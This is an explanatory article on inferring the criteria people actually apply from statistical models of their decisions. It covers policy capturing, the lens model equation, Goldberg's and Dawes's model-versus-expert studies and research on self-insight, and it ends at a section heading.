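# Using models of human decisions to find the criteria people actually apply

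## What it means to model a person's decisions

People who lend money, hire staff, diagnose illness or sentence offenders often cannot fully describe the criteria they use. One way to identify those criteria is to collect many of their past decisions, train a statistical model to predict them, and examine which facts about a case change the predictions. Psychologists have done this with simple equations since the 1950s, and researchers now also do it with neural networks that take in photographs and text.

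Suppose a university tutor reads 300 applications a year and fills 60 places. Each file holds an exam mark, an interview score and a teacher's reference. When colleagues ask what matters most, she says the interview. One colleague then goes through five years of her files and finds that nearly everyone with a top exam mark got a place, including people who interviewed badly. The colleague also finds that a good interview made hardly any difference among applicants with equal marks.

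The tutor's decision is the offer or the refusal, and the mark, the score and the reference are cues. A cue is a piece of information about a case that the decision-maker could use, so a reference she never opens is still a cue. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, in *Brunswik's Lens Model*, compare cues to a lens through which a person views something they cannot see directly. A forecaster has to infer tomorrow's weather from today's temperature, just as the tutor has to infer how an applicant will do in three years' time. Writers in that tradition use "criterion" for the hidden thing, such as tomorrow's weather. In ordinary English a criterion is what someone goes by, and that is the sense that fits the tutor.

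### Two models from the same files

The colleague could train two different models on those files. A model of the decision-maker predicts what the tutor will decide, while an outcome model predicts what happens afterwards, such as what degree the student gets. Both use the same cues, and they can look alike when written out.

Teaching notes from the University of Pennsylvania show the difference with six students, each of whom has two earlier marks, M and P, and a final mark, F. The equation that best fits the real final marks is

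F = 0.71M + 0.33P − 2.3

and the equation that best fits one person's guesses at those marks, J, is

J = 0.50M + 0.49P + 0.76.

The guesser gave the two earlier marks about equal weight, although M should have counted roughly twice as much as P. One student had 80 on M and 50 on P. The real final mark was 71, the guess was 66, and the equation for the guesses gives 65.2, which is within one point of the guess but almost six points below the real mark. A good model of a decision-maker has to reproduce the decision-maker's mistakes, as this equation does. The example is only an illustration, because a close fit is easy to get with six students.

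Waters and Miikkulainen (2013) built a working system of this sort, GRADE, for the computer science department of the University of Texas at Austin. They trained it on the admissions committee's past acceptances and rejections, not on how the students later did. If the committee had overrated some kind of applicant for years, GRADE would have overrated them too. The trained model gave weight to only 58 of the 427 features that encoded a file, and Waters and Miikkulainen thought these weights gave some insight into how committee members evaluate people. But the committee could also see things the model had no access to, such as publications, awards and the standing of whoever wrote the references. Any of these might have mattered a good deal to the committee without appearing among the 58.

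To learn whether a committee chooses well, someone has to bring in outcomes, and the answer varies from place to place. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, reports on psychology graduate students at the University of Oregon. The admissions committee's ratings correlated only .19 with the ratings that faculty gave the same students later, while an outcome model using test scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college reached .38. (The committee's figure comes from just 23 of the 111 students, so the size of the gap is uncertain.)

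King, Bruce and Gilligan (1993), in *The Science of Political Science Graduate Admissions*, found nearly the opposite at Harvard's Department of Government. They first predicted the committee's 14-point scores from grades, a test score, recommendation ratings and the quality of the applicant's college, and found that the committee used all of these systematically. They then used the same measures to predict grades in graduate school. Once they accounted for the committee's score, the other measures added nothing to the prediction, so the committee had apparently already extracted what was useful in them. Modeling the committees' decisions alone, however accurately, could not have revealed this difference between Oregon and Harvard.

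In the Harvard study, a model of the committee's decisions could use every applicant's file, but a model of outcomes could use only the files of those who were admitted and enrolled, because only they had graduate grades. King and colleagues dealt with this by including the committee's score in the equation, and said that admitting some borderline applicants at random would have been better.

Legal research has the same division. *A model for predicting court decisions on child custody* describes work going back to the late 1950s on predicting how courts will rule, and also mentions attempts to predict whether released defendants and convicts will reoffend.

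### Stated, applied and endorsed criteria

The tutor says she goes by the interview, so that is her stated criterion. An applied criterion is a consideration that actually affects someone's decisions by counting for or against an option. If her colleague has read the files correctly, the tutor's applied criterion is the exam mark. An endorsed criterion is one the person would accept, on reflection, as a proper ground for the decision.

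The tutor can state one criterion and apply another without being dishonest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) describes someone who sees two reasons to vacuum early in the morning, a lack of time later and the chance to annoy an inconsiderate neighbour, but acts on only one of them. Similarly, the tutor may consider the interview every time and sincerely regard it as important, but still base her decision on the mark.

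Applied and endorsed criteria differ in the same entry's example of a corrupt Chancellor, who introduces a tax on sugary drinks because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The benefit to the company is a motivating reason, meaning one for which she acts. It is not a normative reason, which the philosopher T. M. Scanlon describes as a consideration that "counts in favour of" acting. If she has a conscience, she would not defend the benefit as a ground for tax policy, and in public she presumably talks about child obesity.

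A person can also state a criterion without endorsing it. Suppose the department's handbook puts exam marks first, and a junior tutor repeats this to every applicant who asks. But he has thought about it and privately believes that marks mostly reflect how much an applicant's parents spent on schooling.

Endorsement is still a fact about the person, though. Someone can reflect at length and keep endorsing a bad criterion, so endorsing a criterion doesn't make it a normative reason, which most philosophers take to be a fact that actually favours the action.

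### Four senses of "tacit"

People often call the criteria behind expert decisions tacit. The word covers at least four situations, and they call for different remedies.

Some things go unsaid because nobody thought they needed saying. Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, followed a group in Glasgow trying to repeat a Russian measurement of how slowly vibrations die away in a sapphire crystal. Western laboratories had failed at it for about twenty years. When a Russian experimenter came to work in Glasgow, the group saw that he hung the crystal on a much shorter thread than they did and spent half as long pumping out the air before each run. Neither habit is hard to describe. Collins suggests that such gaps can arise because the two sides attend to different details, so one does not think to mention what the other does not know to ask about. Similarly, a tutor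 who rejects every physics applicant without a maths qualification may never have mentioned this rule, but would readily do so if a colleague asked.

Other criteria are hard to put into words, as the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in *Tacit Knowing* (1962). He begins with skills. A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to explain how, and may even have an entirely wrong idea of how she does it. The same is true of recognition. A physician has to learn to identify a disease at the bedside because a textbook list of symptoms is not enough to teach it, and everyone can pick out a familiar face, though any description they give would fit millions of people. On his account, we cannot readily report the particulars because we rely on them to attend to the whole they make up. We can still be conscious of them. A skier racing downhill is intensely aware of controlling every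 part of his body but could not state the principle that keeps him upright.

Polanyi accepts that analysis can identify some elements of a skill, as when someone studies a worker's movements one by one. But he holds that such analysis is always incomplete, and that a clue looks different once someone isolates it from the whole. If he is right, a model that lists cues and gives each a weight will leave something out. Polanyi's argument does not settle how much, because it concerns what people can put into words, so that question needs evidence. An outsider might predict a physician's diagnoses very well from features that the physician could never have listed.

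People can also apply a criterion without recognising it, and may describe it wrongly when asked. Polanyi cites experiments in which psychologists briefly showed people nonsense syllables and followed certain ones with an electric shock. People came to anticipate the shock when those syllables appeared, but when the experimenters questioned them, they named the wrong syllables.

Finally, people may know which criteria they apply and conceal them. Collins includes concealment in his classification but finds it philosophically uninteresting. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, notes that for Collins secrets are tacit only relative to particular circumstances and relationships. Lynch thinks the category deserves more attention because it blurs the line between tacit and explicit knowledge. Concealment also matters to anyone studying decisions. A lender who secretly marks down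 applicants from certain districts will not say so in an interview, but the loan records may reveal it.

Distinguishing these situations requires evidence about the tutor beyond a model fitted to records. If she favours applicants from her old school, the school will get the same weight in the model whether she has never mentioned the preference, cannot put it into words, has not noticed it or is hiding it.

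### Causes that are not criteria

Heat is a popular example of an influence that no judge would cite in a ruling. Heyes and Saberian (2019), in *Temperature and Decisions*, reported that US immigration judges made 6.55 percent fewer decisions in the applicant's favour on days that were 10°F warmer, even though they sat indoors with climate control, but the finding has not held up. Spamann (2022), in *Comment on "Temperature and Decisions"*, corrected errors in the data, which cut the estimate by two-thirds and left it indistinguishable from zero. He then extended the period to 1990–2019, which reversed the estimate's sign. Heyes and Saberian replied that the effect returned if Chinese applicants were left out. Roodman (2025), in *Opinion on the Replication Debate over Heyes and Saberian (2019)*, found that exclusion hard to defend and sided with Spamann. Roodman also lists studies from Texas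 and India that find harsher outcomes in hot weather, and one from Australia that finds essentially no effect.

So the example is best treated as a hypothetical. If heat did make rulings harsher, it would be a cause of the decisions and would help to predict them, but it would not be a criterion, because no judge would treat the temperature as a reason to rule against the applicant.

A cause can also affect decisions by changing how much a criterion counts. In *Clouds Make Nerds Look Good*, Simonsohn (2007) analysed 682 university applications, each read by two reviewers, usually on days with different cloud cover. The estimated weight on academic ratings was 1.80 on cloudy days and 1.46 on sunny days, while the weight on social qualities such as leadership was 1.11 on cloudy days and 2.40 on sunny days. Cloud cover had no overall effect on how many applicants the reviewers recommended. Academic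 strength was a criterion in both kinds of weather, and cloud cover, if the result is real, changed only how much it counted. The result is quite uncertain, because it comes from a single study with modest statistical significance that draws on earlier work linking sunshine to mood. In *Rain & Happiness* (2015), Simonsohn discusses two failures to replicate the best-known result from that earlier work, though he concedes that they differed from the original in design.

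Two steps can distinguish a person's criteria from factors that merely cause their decisions. The first is to change one factor, keep everything else about the case fixed, and see whether the decision changes. If it does, the second is to ask whether the person treats that factor as counting for or against. A colleague could give the tutor two files that differ only in the exam mark, or give a judge the same file on a hot day and a cool one. Both the mark and the heat might change the decision, but only the mark would pass the second step.

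The second step is harder than it looks, because asking people will not reveal criteria that they conceal or fail to recognise. Their behaviour can provide evidence. Maths marks are more likely to be one of the tutor's criteria if she looks for the mark when it is missing from a file, gives it more weight for applicants in physics than in French, or mentions it when she argues with a colleague about an offer. A judge affected by a hot afternoon does not look up the temperature or cite it in arguments about a case. It also matters what information people have, because they cannot weigh a fact they don't know. GRADE included a number for each applicant's college, computed from how often the committee had admitted people from there before. Waters and Miikkulainen used it as a substitute for what the faculty knew about colleges' reputations. A large weight on that number would suggest that reputation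 was a criterion, but it would be little evidence that the professors were consulting admission rates.

A person can be ashamed of a criterion she actually applies. The tutor may be embarrassed to learn how much she favours her old school and disown the preference, although the school had been counting in the applicant's favour all along. The case is less clear if an interviewer warms to good-looking applicants without believing that their looks are a reason to favour them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dispute over whether taking something as a reason requires believing that it is one, or whether it only has to seem like one, as a stick in water seems bent even to someone who knows it is straight. The applicant's looks are a mere cause on the first view, but they could be a criterion on the second if they struck the interviewer as a point in the applicant's favour.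 A model of the interviewer's decisions would be the same whether the looks were a criterion or a mere cause.

Anyone who finds a criterion in a model therefore has to ask both whether the model describes the person and whether anyone should adopt the criterion. The tutor's colleague could be right that the tutor goes by exam marks, and the department could still reasonably want her to go by interviews. An outcome model helps answer the second question only after someone has decided which outcome to care about. King and colleagues had to use graduate grades because Harvard destroyed most application files after four years, and they said that grades are not the same as success in graduate school or in a profession.

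## Estimating how much each piece of information counts

The tutor's colleague read old files and concluded that exam marks outweighed interviews. Policy capturing, also called judgment analysis, quantifies that kind of impression. A researcher collects one person's decisions on many cases, finds the equation that best predicts those decisions from the cues, and uses it to estimate how much each cue counts.

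### How a study works

*Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018) illustrates the method with a study of bail that Dhami and Ayton ran in Britain. They posted 41 invented cases to 81 judges, who chose unconditional release, conditional release or custody for each defendant. Nine cues varied from case to case, including the seriousness of the offence and the strength of the defendant's community ties. Dhami and Ayton chose the cues by reading legal guidelines and earlier research, interviewing judges and watching bail hearings.

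An equation can give weight only to cues that someone has listed. Armstrong (2001), in *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, advises asking several experts which cues they use, then adding others they may not be aware of using. For example, an interviewer who thinks she is assessing job skills may be responding to a candidate's height or accent. But Armstrong warns that regression can seldom handle more than about five cues well, so a researcher usually has to drop some before finding out whether they matter.

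Once the decisions are in, the researcher fits the equation. If the tutor rates each applicant out of ten, it might be

rating = a + b₁(mark) + b₂(interview) + b₃(reference) + e

where a is a constant, each b is a cue weight, and e is whatever the rest of the equation fails to account for. Regression picks the weights that make the squared values of e as small as possible in total. If b₁ comes out at 0.1, ten extra marks raise the predicted rating by one point, provided the interview and the reference stay the same.

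These weights depend on units, so a weight per exam mark and a weight per interview point are not comparable. Researchers usually rescale every variable so that one unit is one standard deviation, and they call the resulting weights beta weights. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, went a step further and defined a cue's relative weight as

w = βr / R²

Here β is the cue's beta weight, r is the correlation between that cue and the decisions, and R is the correlation between the equation's predictions and the decisions. R² is the share of the variation in the decisions that the equation accounts for. Each relative weight is the fraction of R² attributed to that cue, so the relative weights add up to 1. Suppose the tutor uses only the mark (β = .8) and the interview (β = .3), and the two are uncorrelated. Then r equals β for each cue, R² is .64 + .09 =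 .73, and the relative weights are .64/.73 = .88 for the mark and .09/.73 = .12 for the interview.

To improve forecasts, Armstrong advises discarding any cue whose weight has the opposite sign from what the expert believes. Anyone trying to learn what the tutor goes by should keep such cues, because a weight that contradicts her beliefs could be the study's most informative result.

An equation fits the cases it came from better than it fits new ones, so the researcher sets some cases aside and tests the equation on those. Dhami and Ayton set aside seven. They also included seven duplicates to check whether judges decided the same case the same way twice, because inconsistency limits how well any equation could predict a judge's decisions.

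With seven cases set aside, at most 34 remained for estimating nine weights for each judge, or fewer than four per weight. Dawes says that regression needs 15 or 20 cases per cue before its weights predict new cases better than equal weights do. He was writing about predicting outcomes, and people's decisions are often easier to predict, so fewer cases may be enough. Still, a small study can miss a cue that the person uses, and Dhami and Mumpower report that captured policies typically contain only about three cues with statistically significant weights.

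### Invented cases and real ones

Dhami and Ayton used invented cases, as many researchers do. A major advantage of invented cases is that the researcher can make the cues independent of one another. In real files, applicants with high marks tend to have warm references too, so an equation may not show whether the marks or the references influenced the tutor. In invented files, high marks can appear with lukewarm references as often as with warm ones. Independent cues also reduce the number of cases needed. As a rough guide, Armstrong recommends at least 20 cases if they are invented and more than 100 if they are real.

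The disadvantage of independent cues is that they are unrealistic. A tutor who sees an applicant with brilliant marks and a dreadful reference might suspect a personal grudge and ignore the reference, which she would never do with an ordinary file. The weights would then describe how she handles unusual applicants. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, gathered results from 259 judgment tasks. Where they could determine how strongly the cues were correlated, 62 percent of the laboratory tasks had uncorrelated cues, while every field task had at least some correlation.

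Egon Brunswik, the psychologist who introduced the lens comparison, thought researchers should sample cases as carefully as they sample people, drawing them from the population to which they want to generalise. He called this representative design. As a compromise, his student Kenneth Hammond suggested constructing cases with the ranges and correlations found in real ones. In one study, Hammond and his colleagues had 21 highway engineers judge the safety of 40 highways, described by ten cues that came mostly from highway department records. Few researchers have followed either approach. Hammond admitted that he had not always done so, for fear of becoming "isolated and ostracized" in his profession.

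Invented cases are better for separating two cues that usually occur together, while real cases are better for finding out how much each cue contributes to a person's actual decisions. For example, a tutor might care a great deal about references in principle, but references might explain almost none of her offers because nearly every reference she receives is glowing.

### From ears of corn to clinical psychology

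In a 1923 agricultural article, Henry Wallace, later vice-president of the United States, proposed using linear equations to analyse "what is on the corn judge's mind" (quoted by Dawes). At the time, experts rated ears of corn by eye to predict the crop. Wallace drew on a 1917 study by Hughes, in which experts had rated 500 ears. Armstrong reports that the experts largely agreed with one another, and that an equation for a typical expert closely reproduced the ratings but correlated only weakly with the actual yield. The equation showed that the experts put too much weight on the length of the ear.

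Love and Wentz (1917) give a reason to believe this in *Correlations between ear characters and yield in corn*. Of the seed-ear features they measured, including length and weight, only average circumference was significantly related to yield. So the experts shared a criterion that was easy to recover from their ratings but of little use for predicting yield. Hughes did not report how accurate the experts' ratings were, which left open whether the equation predicted yield any better than they did.

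Psychologists came to the method about thirty years later through the study of perception. Brunswik had used correlations to describe how people perceive things from several imperfect cues, and in 1955 Hammond applied this approach to clinicians. In one of his examples, his student Todd had asked ten clinicians to estimate 78 patients' IQs from the patients' responses to the Rorschach inkblot test. Equations with four cues, fitted to each clinician's estimates for 39 of the patients, predicted that clinician's estimates for the other 39 with a median correlation of .85. The equations also showed that some clinicians relied on cues unrelated to IQ and neglected others that were related to it.

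Hoffman then asked how good such a fit has to be before it counts as a complete description. He described two people who each rated the intelligence of 100 others from profiles of nine cues, then rated the same profiles again several days later. The equation's predictions correlated .948 with the first rater's ratings and .829 with the second's. On profiles not used in the fitting, the correlations were .937 and .837.

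Interpreting these figures requires knowing how consistent each rater was. The first rater's two sets of ratings correlated .876, and the second rater's correlated .836. The equation therefore predicted the first rater's ratings better than the rater's own second attempt did. This can happen because a second attempt adds new random error, while an equation gives the same answer every time.

If a rater's inconsistency is random, the highest correlation that any model can be expected to reach is the square root of the rater's reliability, which is .936 for the first rater and .914 for the second. Hoffman divided each model's correlation by this maximum. The result was slightly above 1 for the first rater, which can happen by chance in a sample, so a weighted sum of the nine cues left essentially nothing to explain. For the second rater it was .907, which squares to about .82, and Hoffman estimated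 that the equation missed the remaining 17.7 percent of that rater's consistent variation.

Hoffman chose these two raters as illustrations, so their figures do not show what is typical. (He also had them divide 100 points among the cues to express their own view of the weights, and one rater's points came much closer to the equation than the other's.)

### The lens model equation

So far the equations describe only the person. In 1964 Hammond and his colleagues worked out how the person's accuracy depends on two equations, one for the decisions and one for the outcomes, and Ledyard Tucker simplified their formula in the same year:

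rₐ = G Rₑ Rₛ + C √(1 − Rₑ²) √(1 − Rₛ²)

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, applied it to 29 clinical psychologists. Each had looked at the profiles of 861 psychiatric patients on the MMPI, a personality questionnaire that gives 11 scores, and rated how likely each patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. Goldberg compared these ratings with the patients' actual diagnoses. The table defines the five terms and gives their averages across the psychologists.

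| Term | Meaning | Average |
|---|---|---|
| rₐ | Correlation between the person's judgments and the outcome | .28 |
| Rₑ | Correlation between the outcome and the best linear prediction of it from the cues | .46 |
| Rₛ | Correlation between the person's judgments and the best linear prediction of them from the same cues | .77 |
| G | Correlation between the two sets of predictions | .68 |
| C | Correlation between what the two equations leave unexplained | .08 |

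Rₑ is the fit of the outcome model, and Rₛ is the fit of the model of the decision-maker. G measures how similarly the two models rank the cases.

The formula is a consequence of how regression works, not a psychological theory. Regression splits each judgment, and each outcome, into a part that the cues predict and a remainder that is uncorrelated with any weighted sum of the cues. Judgments and outcomes can therefore correlate only through their predicted parts, which gives the first term, or through their remainders, which gives the second. The R's and square roots appear because, once every variable has a standard deviation of 1, the predicted part has a standard deviation of R and the remainder √(1 − R²).

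With Goldberg's averages, the first term is .68 × .46 × .77, or about .24. The second is .08 × .89 × .64, or about .05. They add up to .29, and the clinicians' actual average was .28. The difference comes from rounding and averaging.

### Why the model can do better than the person

If a hospital replaces a clinician with the equation fitted to that clinician's ratings, Rₛ becomes 1, because the equation predicts its own ratings perfectly. The second term disappears and the first becomes G × Rₑ, which is .68 × .46, or .31. The equation is therefore slightly more accurate than the clinician, even though it was fitted without the patients' actual diagnoses.

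Replacing the average clinician's ratings with the equation's loses about .05 of accuracy, because the equation drops everything in the ratings that did not follow from a weighted sum of the scores, and a little of that was valid. But the equation also applies the weights without lapses, which adds about .07. Goldberg attributes much of the clinicians' inconsistency to causes such as boredom, fatigue and illness. These errors are unrelated to the patient's condition, so removing them can only help.

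Goldberg found that 86 percent of the models predicted the diagnoses better than the clinicians they modeled. He then fitted the models to only some of the patients and tested model and clinician on the rest. When he used half of the patients for fitting, 86 percent of the models still did better than their clinicians. This fell to 79 percent with a seventh of the patients and 72 percent with a tenth.

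The advantage is reliable but small. Replacing the average clinician with a model of that clinician's judgments raised accuracy from .28 to .31, while an outcome model fitted to the diagnoses reached .46. Averaging the ratings of all 29 clinicians gave .35, which was better than the typical model, and modelling that average lowered accuracy to .33. Averaging had already removed most of the random error, so the model had little left to remove. The advantage also varied by site, and at two of the seven hospitals and clinics the patients came from, the typical clinician did better than the typical model.

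Other studies mostly found the same thing. Armstrong counted eleven comparisons between experts and models of them. The models did better in eight, the experts did better in one, and two were ties. Dawes discusses a study by Libby that seems to be an exception. In it, 43 bank loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right about 74 percent of the firms and their models about 72 percent. But some of the financial ratios had very uneven distributions. When Goldberg rescaled those ratios before fitting the models, and changed nothing else, 72 percent of the models did better than the officers they came from.

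Consistency also lets us apply a person's policy to cases they never saw. *"Noise" and Social Judgment Theory* (Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth, 2021) describes a dispute over women's pay at Bowling Green State University in the 1970s. Forty-two faculty members assigned salaries to 175 profiles that did not mention gender. Roose and Doherty then used the 42 resulting equations to calculate what 349 real colleagues should have earned and compared this with their actual pay. They found modest sex bias, and the university adjusted some salaries.

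Applying a policy more consistently helps only if the policy has some merit. Armstrong gives the example of academic reviewers who are biased against surprising findings. A model of such a reviewer would reject every surprising paper, whereas the inconsistent human occasionally accepts one. A consistent corn expert would likewise have overrated long ears every time.

### Do the person's own weights matter?

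Dawes found the same advantage in his study of psychology admissions at Oregon, where a model of the committee scored .25 and the committee scored .19. In 1971 he explained this much as Goldberg had, saying that the committee applied sound principles unevenly and that the model extracted those principles from its behaviour.

A year later, in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, Dawes (1972) withdrew the explanation, writing "I was wrong." He had asked an assistant to build models with randomly generated weights. Each cue counted in the sensible direction, so that higher grades always helped, but by an arbitrary amount. They made 10,000 such models for each of several studies. The table gives the models' average correlations with the outcome, along with those for models that weighted every cue equally.

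| What people predicted | People | Models of them | Random weights | Equal weights | Outcome model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Graduate grades, students at Illinois predicting | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Graduate grades, students at Oregon predicting | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Faculty ratings, Oregon admissions committee | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |
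| Values that experimenters gave to drawn ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | .97 |

Models of people clearly beat random weights only in the ellipse experiment, where participants learned the right answer after every trial. For the Oregon committee, random weights did considerably better than the committee's own. Equal weights beat the models of people in every study. In three studies they also beat an outcome model tested on new cases, because there were too few cases for regression to estimate its weights well.

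Different weights often produce similar rankings. If two cues are unrelated, a score that counts the first twice as much as the second still correlates .80 with a score that does the reverse. Once the signs are right, a wide range of weights works almost equally well. Dawes later held that experts contribute mainly by knowing which cues to look at and in which direction each one points, and that they are much worse at combining them.

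None of this contradicts the lens model equation. Removing inconsistency improves accuracy, but a model with random weights is just as free of inconsistency. Dawes's result therefore shows that a model can predict outcomes better than a person does without having captured that person's expertise. To find out whether the mark counts for twice as much as the interview, the tutor's colleague has to check against the tutor's own decisions, with enough cases to estimate the weights precisely.

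### What hundreds of studies found

Karelaia and Hogarth's 259 tasks came from 78 papers published between 1954 and 2006 and involved almost 320,000 individual judgments. On average, people's judgments correlated .55 with the outcome. The best linear equation for predicting the judgments correlated .80 with them (Rₛ), the best one for predicting the outcome correlated .79 with it (Rₑ), and the two equations' predictions correlated .81 with each other (G). Replacing people with models of them would have raised average accuracy from .55 to .64, but Karelaia and Hogarth calculated this from the lens model equation and point out that a real test needs new cases.

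Many of these tasks were laboratory exercises in which students learned to predict an invented quantity, so the averages may overstate how accurate people usually are. *A Meta-Analysis of Judgment Achievement as Defined by the Lens Model Equation*, which covers 1,032 people and 43 tasks in fields such as medicine, business and education, found an average accuracy of only .42, ranging from .22 in psychology to .58 in a mixed group of other professions. Practice probably explains much of the difference between the two sets of results, since accuracy in Karelaia and Hogarth's data averaged .60 on tasks that allowed people to learn over several rounds and .44 on those that did not.

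The models fit similarly well in laboratory tasks (Rₛ = .80) and in the field (.84), and for novices (.79) and experts (.83). A linear equation on a few cues predicts most people's judgments fairly well, whether they are students looking at bar charts or professionals at work.

On average, models were more accurate than the novices they were based on by .11, but more accurate than the experts by only .01. C, the correlation between the two remainders, was .17 for experts and .03 for novices. Experts therefore seem to have been using something valid that the equations left out, and replacing them with models would have lost it. The comparison is rough, because only 27 of the tasks involved experts and because Karelaia and Hogarth had to assume that C was zero in many experiments that did not report it.

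### What the equation leaves out

An Rₛ of .80 means that a weighted sum of the listed cues leaves about a third of the variation in people's judgments unexplained, and the share is often larger. Doherty and his colleagues describe a study of 16 insurance agency managers who rated job applicants from files with 66 cues. On new cases, the predictions from each manager's equation correlated between .45 and .70 with that manager's ratings, so at least half of the variation was unexplained for every manager.

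Doherty and colleagues treat the unexplained part as a measure of inconsistency, and some of it surely is. When Roose and Doherty averaged the managers' ratings, an equation fitted the average better (.74) than it had fitted any individual, as one would expect if random lapses cancelled out. But averaging also cancels stable habits peculiar to one manager. And with 200 files for 66 cues, some of the poor fit may come from badly estimated weights. Only repeated cases show directly how much of the unexplained part is inconsistency. For Hoffman's second rater, the equation left 31 percent of the variation unexplained, and the repeated ratings suggest that roughly half of that was inconsistency.

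The other half must have had some stable source. Hoffman's raters saw only the nine numbers, so this rater was presumably combining them in a way that a weighted sum cannot express, although remembering some of the earlier ratings would also make a rater look more stable. The tutor would be doing something similar if she let the interview decide borderline cases but ignored it for applicants with very high or very low marks. Her equation would give the interview a modest weight, averaged over all applicants, which would be wrong for nearly every one of them. Researchers can add terms for such rules, for instance by multiplying two cues together, but only for rules they have thought of. A plain weighted sum can also closely approximate many other kinds of rule, so a rater may be using one of them even when the remainder is small.

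With real files, the person may also have used a cue nobody listed. Karelaia and Hogarth found that C averaged .03 when researchers gave people the values of the cues, but .13 when people had to find or assess the cues for themselves, which suggests that they noticed things the researchers had not recorded. Oregon's committee could have done the same with reference letters, and the Texas committee with publications and awards.

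A positive C is useful evidence because random lapses correlate with outcomes only by chance. A C of zero is much harder to interpret. Suppose the tutor favours applicants from her old school, nobody has listed the school as a cue, and its pupils do neither better nor worse at university than anyone else. Her preference will be part of the remainder, along with her lapses of attention, and will not show up in C. The colleague might still notice that, when she is given the same files again, she makes nearly the same decisions, including the ones the equation gets wrong.

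## How well people can state their own criteria

The tutor says the interview matters most, but the equation fitted to her decisions gives most of the weight to the exam mark. To measure the gap, researchers usually put her opinion in the same form as the equation's weights by asking her to divide 100 points among the cues according to how much each one counted. Suppose she gives 60 points to the interview, 30 to the mark and 10 to the reference. In the earlier worked example, the relative weights were 12 percent for the interview and 88 percent for the mark. Researchers measure self-insight by correlating the two sets of weights, or by checking how well her points would have predicted her decisions.

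Hoffman had people use points to show how much each cue mattered because they seldom felt confident explaining this in words. They understood the task easily, and nobody had to interpret their answers. Even people who believed they followed complicated rules were generally content with this method.

Of the two people who rated intelligence, the one whose ratings were more predictable gave the less accurate points, which were far off for three of the nine cues. So a person can follow a simple policy very consistently and still describe it wrongly.

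### A psychologist's own account

Points cannot express a rule such as "the interview matters only for borderline applicants", so Hoffman also studied a counselling psychologist, D, who had described such rules at length. D rated people's sociability from their scores on eight personality scales. A high rating usually required high scores on at least two of three scales (exhibitionism, dominance and heterosexuality) and an abasement score that was not high. The other four scales worked in pairs. Change and affiliation, for example, affected the rating only if both were quite high or both quite low.

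Hoffman turned this account into an equation. He multiplied the scores within each pair and rescaled everything so that scores near the average counted for little and extreme scores for a lot. The equation's predictions correlated .88 with D's ratings, while those of a plain weighted sum of the scales did slightly better, at .91. D had also overrated the importance of both pairs. Hoffman suggested that people may like to think of themselves as more complex than they are.

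Hoffman acknowledged that this is a lot to conclude from one person. The test also depends on how he turned D's rule into an equation. Multiplying two scores only roughly captures a rule that applies when both are extreme, so D may have had a real rule that the equation expressed badly. But the plain sum already accounted for 83 percent of the variation in D's ratings, so the rule cannot have made much difference to most of them.

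### Doctors who claimed more cues than they used

Evans, Harries and colleagues (1995), in *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies*, studied 35 family doctors in and around Plymouth. The doctors read 130 descriptions of invented patients with raised cholesterol, each covering 13 cues, and marked on a scale how likely they were to prescribe a cholesterol-lowering drug. Afterwards they rated each cue from 0 to 10 for how much it affected their decisions. The table compares these ratings with the cues' effects on the doctors' judgments for seven of the cues. A minus sign means the cue made doctors less likely to prescribe.

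| Cue | Doctors who said it counted (of 34) | Doctors with a significant weight (of 33) | Median rating | Average estimated weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cholesterol level | 34 | 31 | 9 | .38 |
| Diabetes | 31 | 22 | 7 | .15 |
| Patient's attitude to treatment | 27 | 16 | 6 | .17 |
| Family history of heart disease | 31 | 7 | 7 | .06 |
| High blood pressure | 32 | 8 | 6 | .06 |
| Evidence of arteriosclerosis | 28 | 6 | 6 | .09 |
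| Smoking | 30 | 14 | −3.5 | −.09 |

Most of the errors involved cues that doctors said they had used but that the regression did not detect. When doctors said that they had ignored a cue, they usually had. Each doctor had only about four significant cues on average.

Counting significant weights exaggerates the problem, though. With 130 cases and 13 cues, a typical doctor's weight had to be larger than about .14 to reach significance, so a doctor could use family history a little without its weight being significant. The average weight for family history across the 33 doctors was small but larger than chance would easily produce, so some of the 26 doctors without a significant weight were probably using it a little. They still overstated how much they used it, rating it nearly as highly as cholesterol when its average weight was only about a sixth as large.

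*Judgement Analysis of Patient Management* (Harries, 1995) reports two more decisions from the same project. Thirty-four of the doctors decided whether to prescribe drugs to prevent migraine, and 12 decided whether to prescribe hormone replacement therapy. On each of the three tasks, the average correlation between a doctor's stated and estimated weights was between .66 and .69. The stated weights accounted for 21 percent of the variation in the cholesterol decisions, and the fitted equation for 42 percent. The equation had an advantage because Harries fitted it to the same decisions, but other researchers have found that stated weights also do worse than fitted equations on new cases.

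In *Clinical judgment in rheumatoid arthritis. II*, two rheumatologists assessed how active the disease was in real patients and in written descriptions of patients. Three clinical variables accounted for over 94 percent of the variation in their assessments, but the models of their judgments differed markedly from the doctors' own view of how they made them. The use of written cases is unlikely to explain the difference, since *Clinical judgment in rheumatoid arthritis. I* reports a correlation of .90 between assessments of written cases and of the same patients seen in person.

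In a study that Harries reviews, Kirwan and colleagues tested whether 89 physicians' stated weights predicted their decisions better than a formula that weighted every cue equally. For 49 of the physicians, the equal weights predicted better. When Summers and colleagues had students rate nations on four cues, 98 percent said they had used all four, but the analysis found that only 26 percent had.

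Some results are more encouraging. When Cook and Stewart had faculty members and graduate students judge applications for financial aid from only three cues, the participants described their own policies nearly as well as a regression could. The weights they said they used accounted for 72 to 76 percent of the variation in their judgments, while equations fitted to those judgments accounted for 79 to 83 percent.

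### Observing reasons or inferring them

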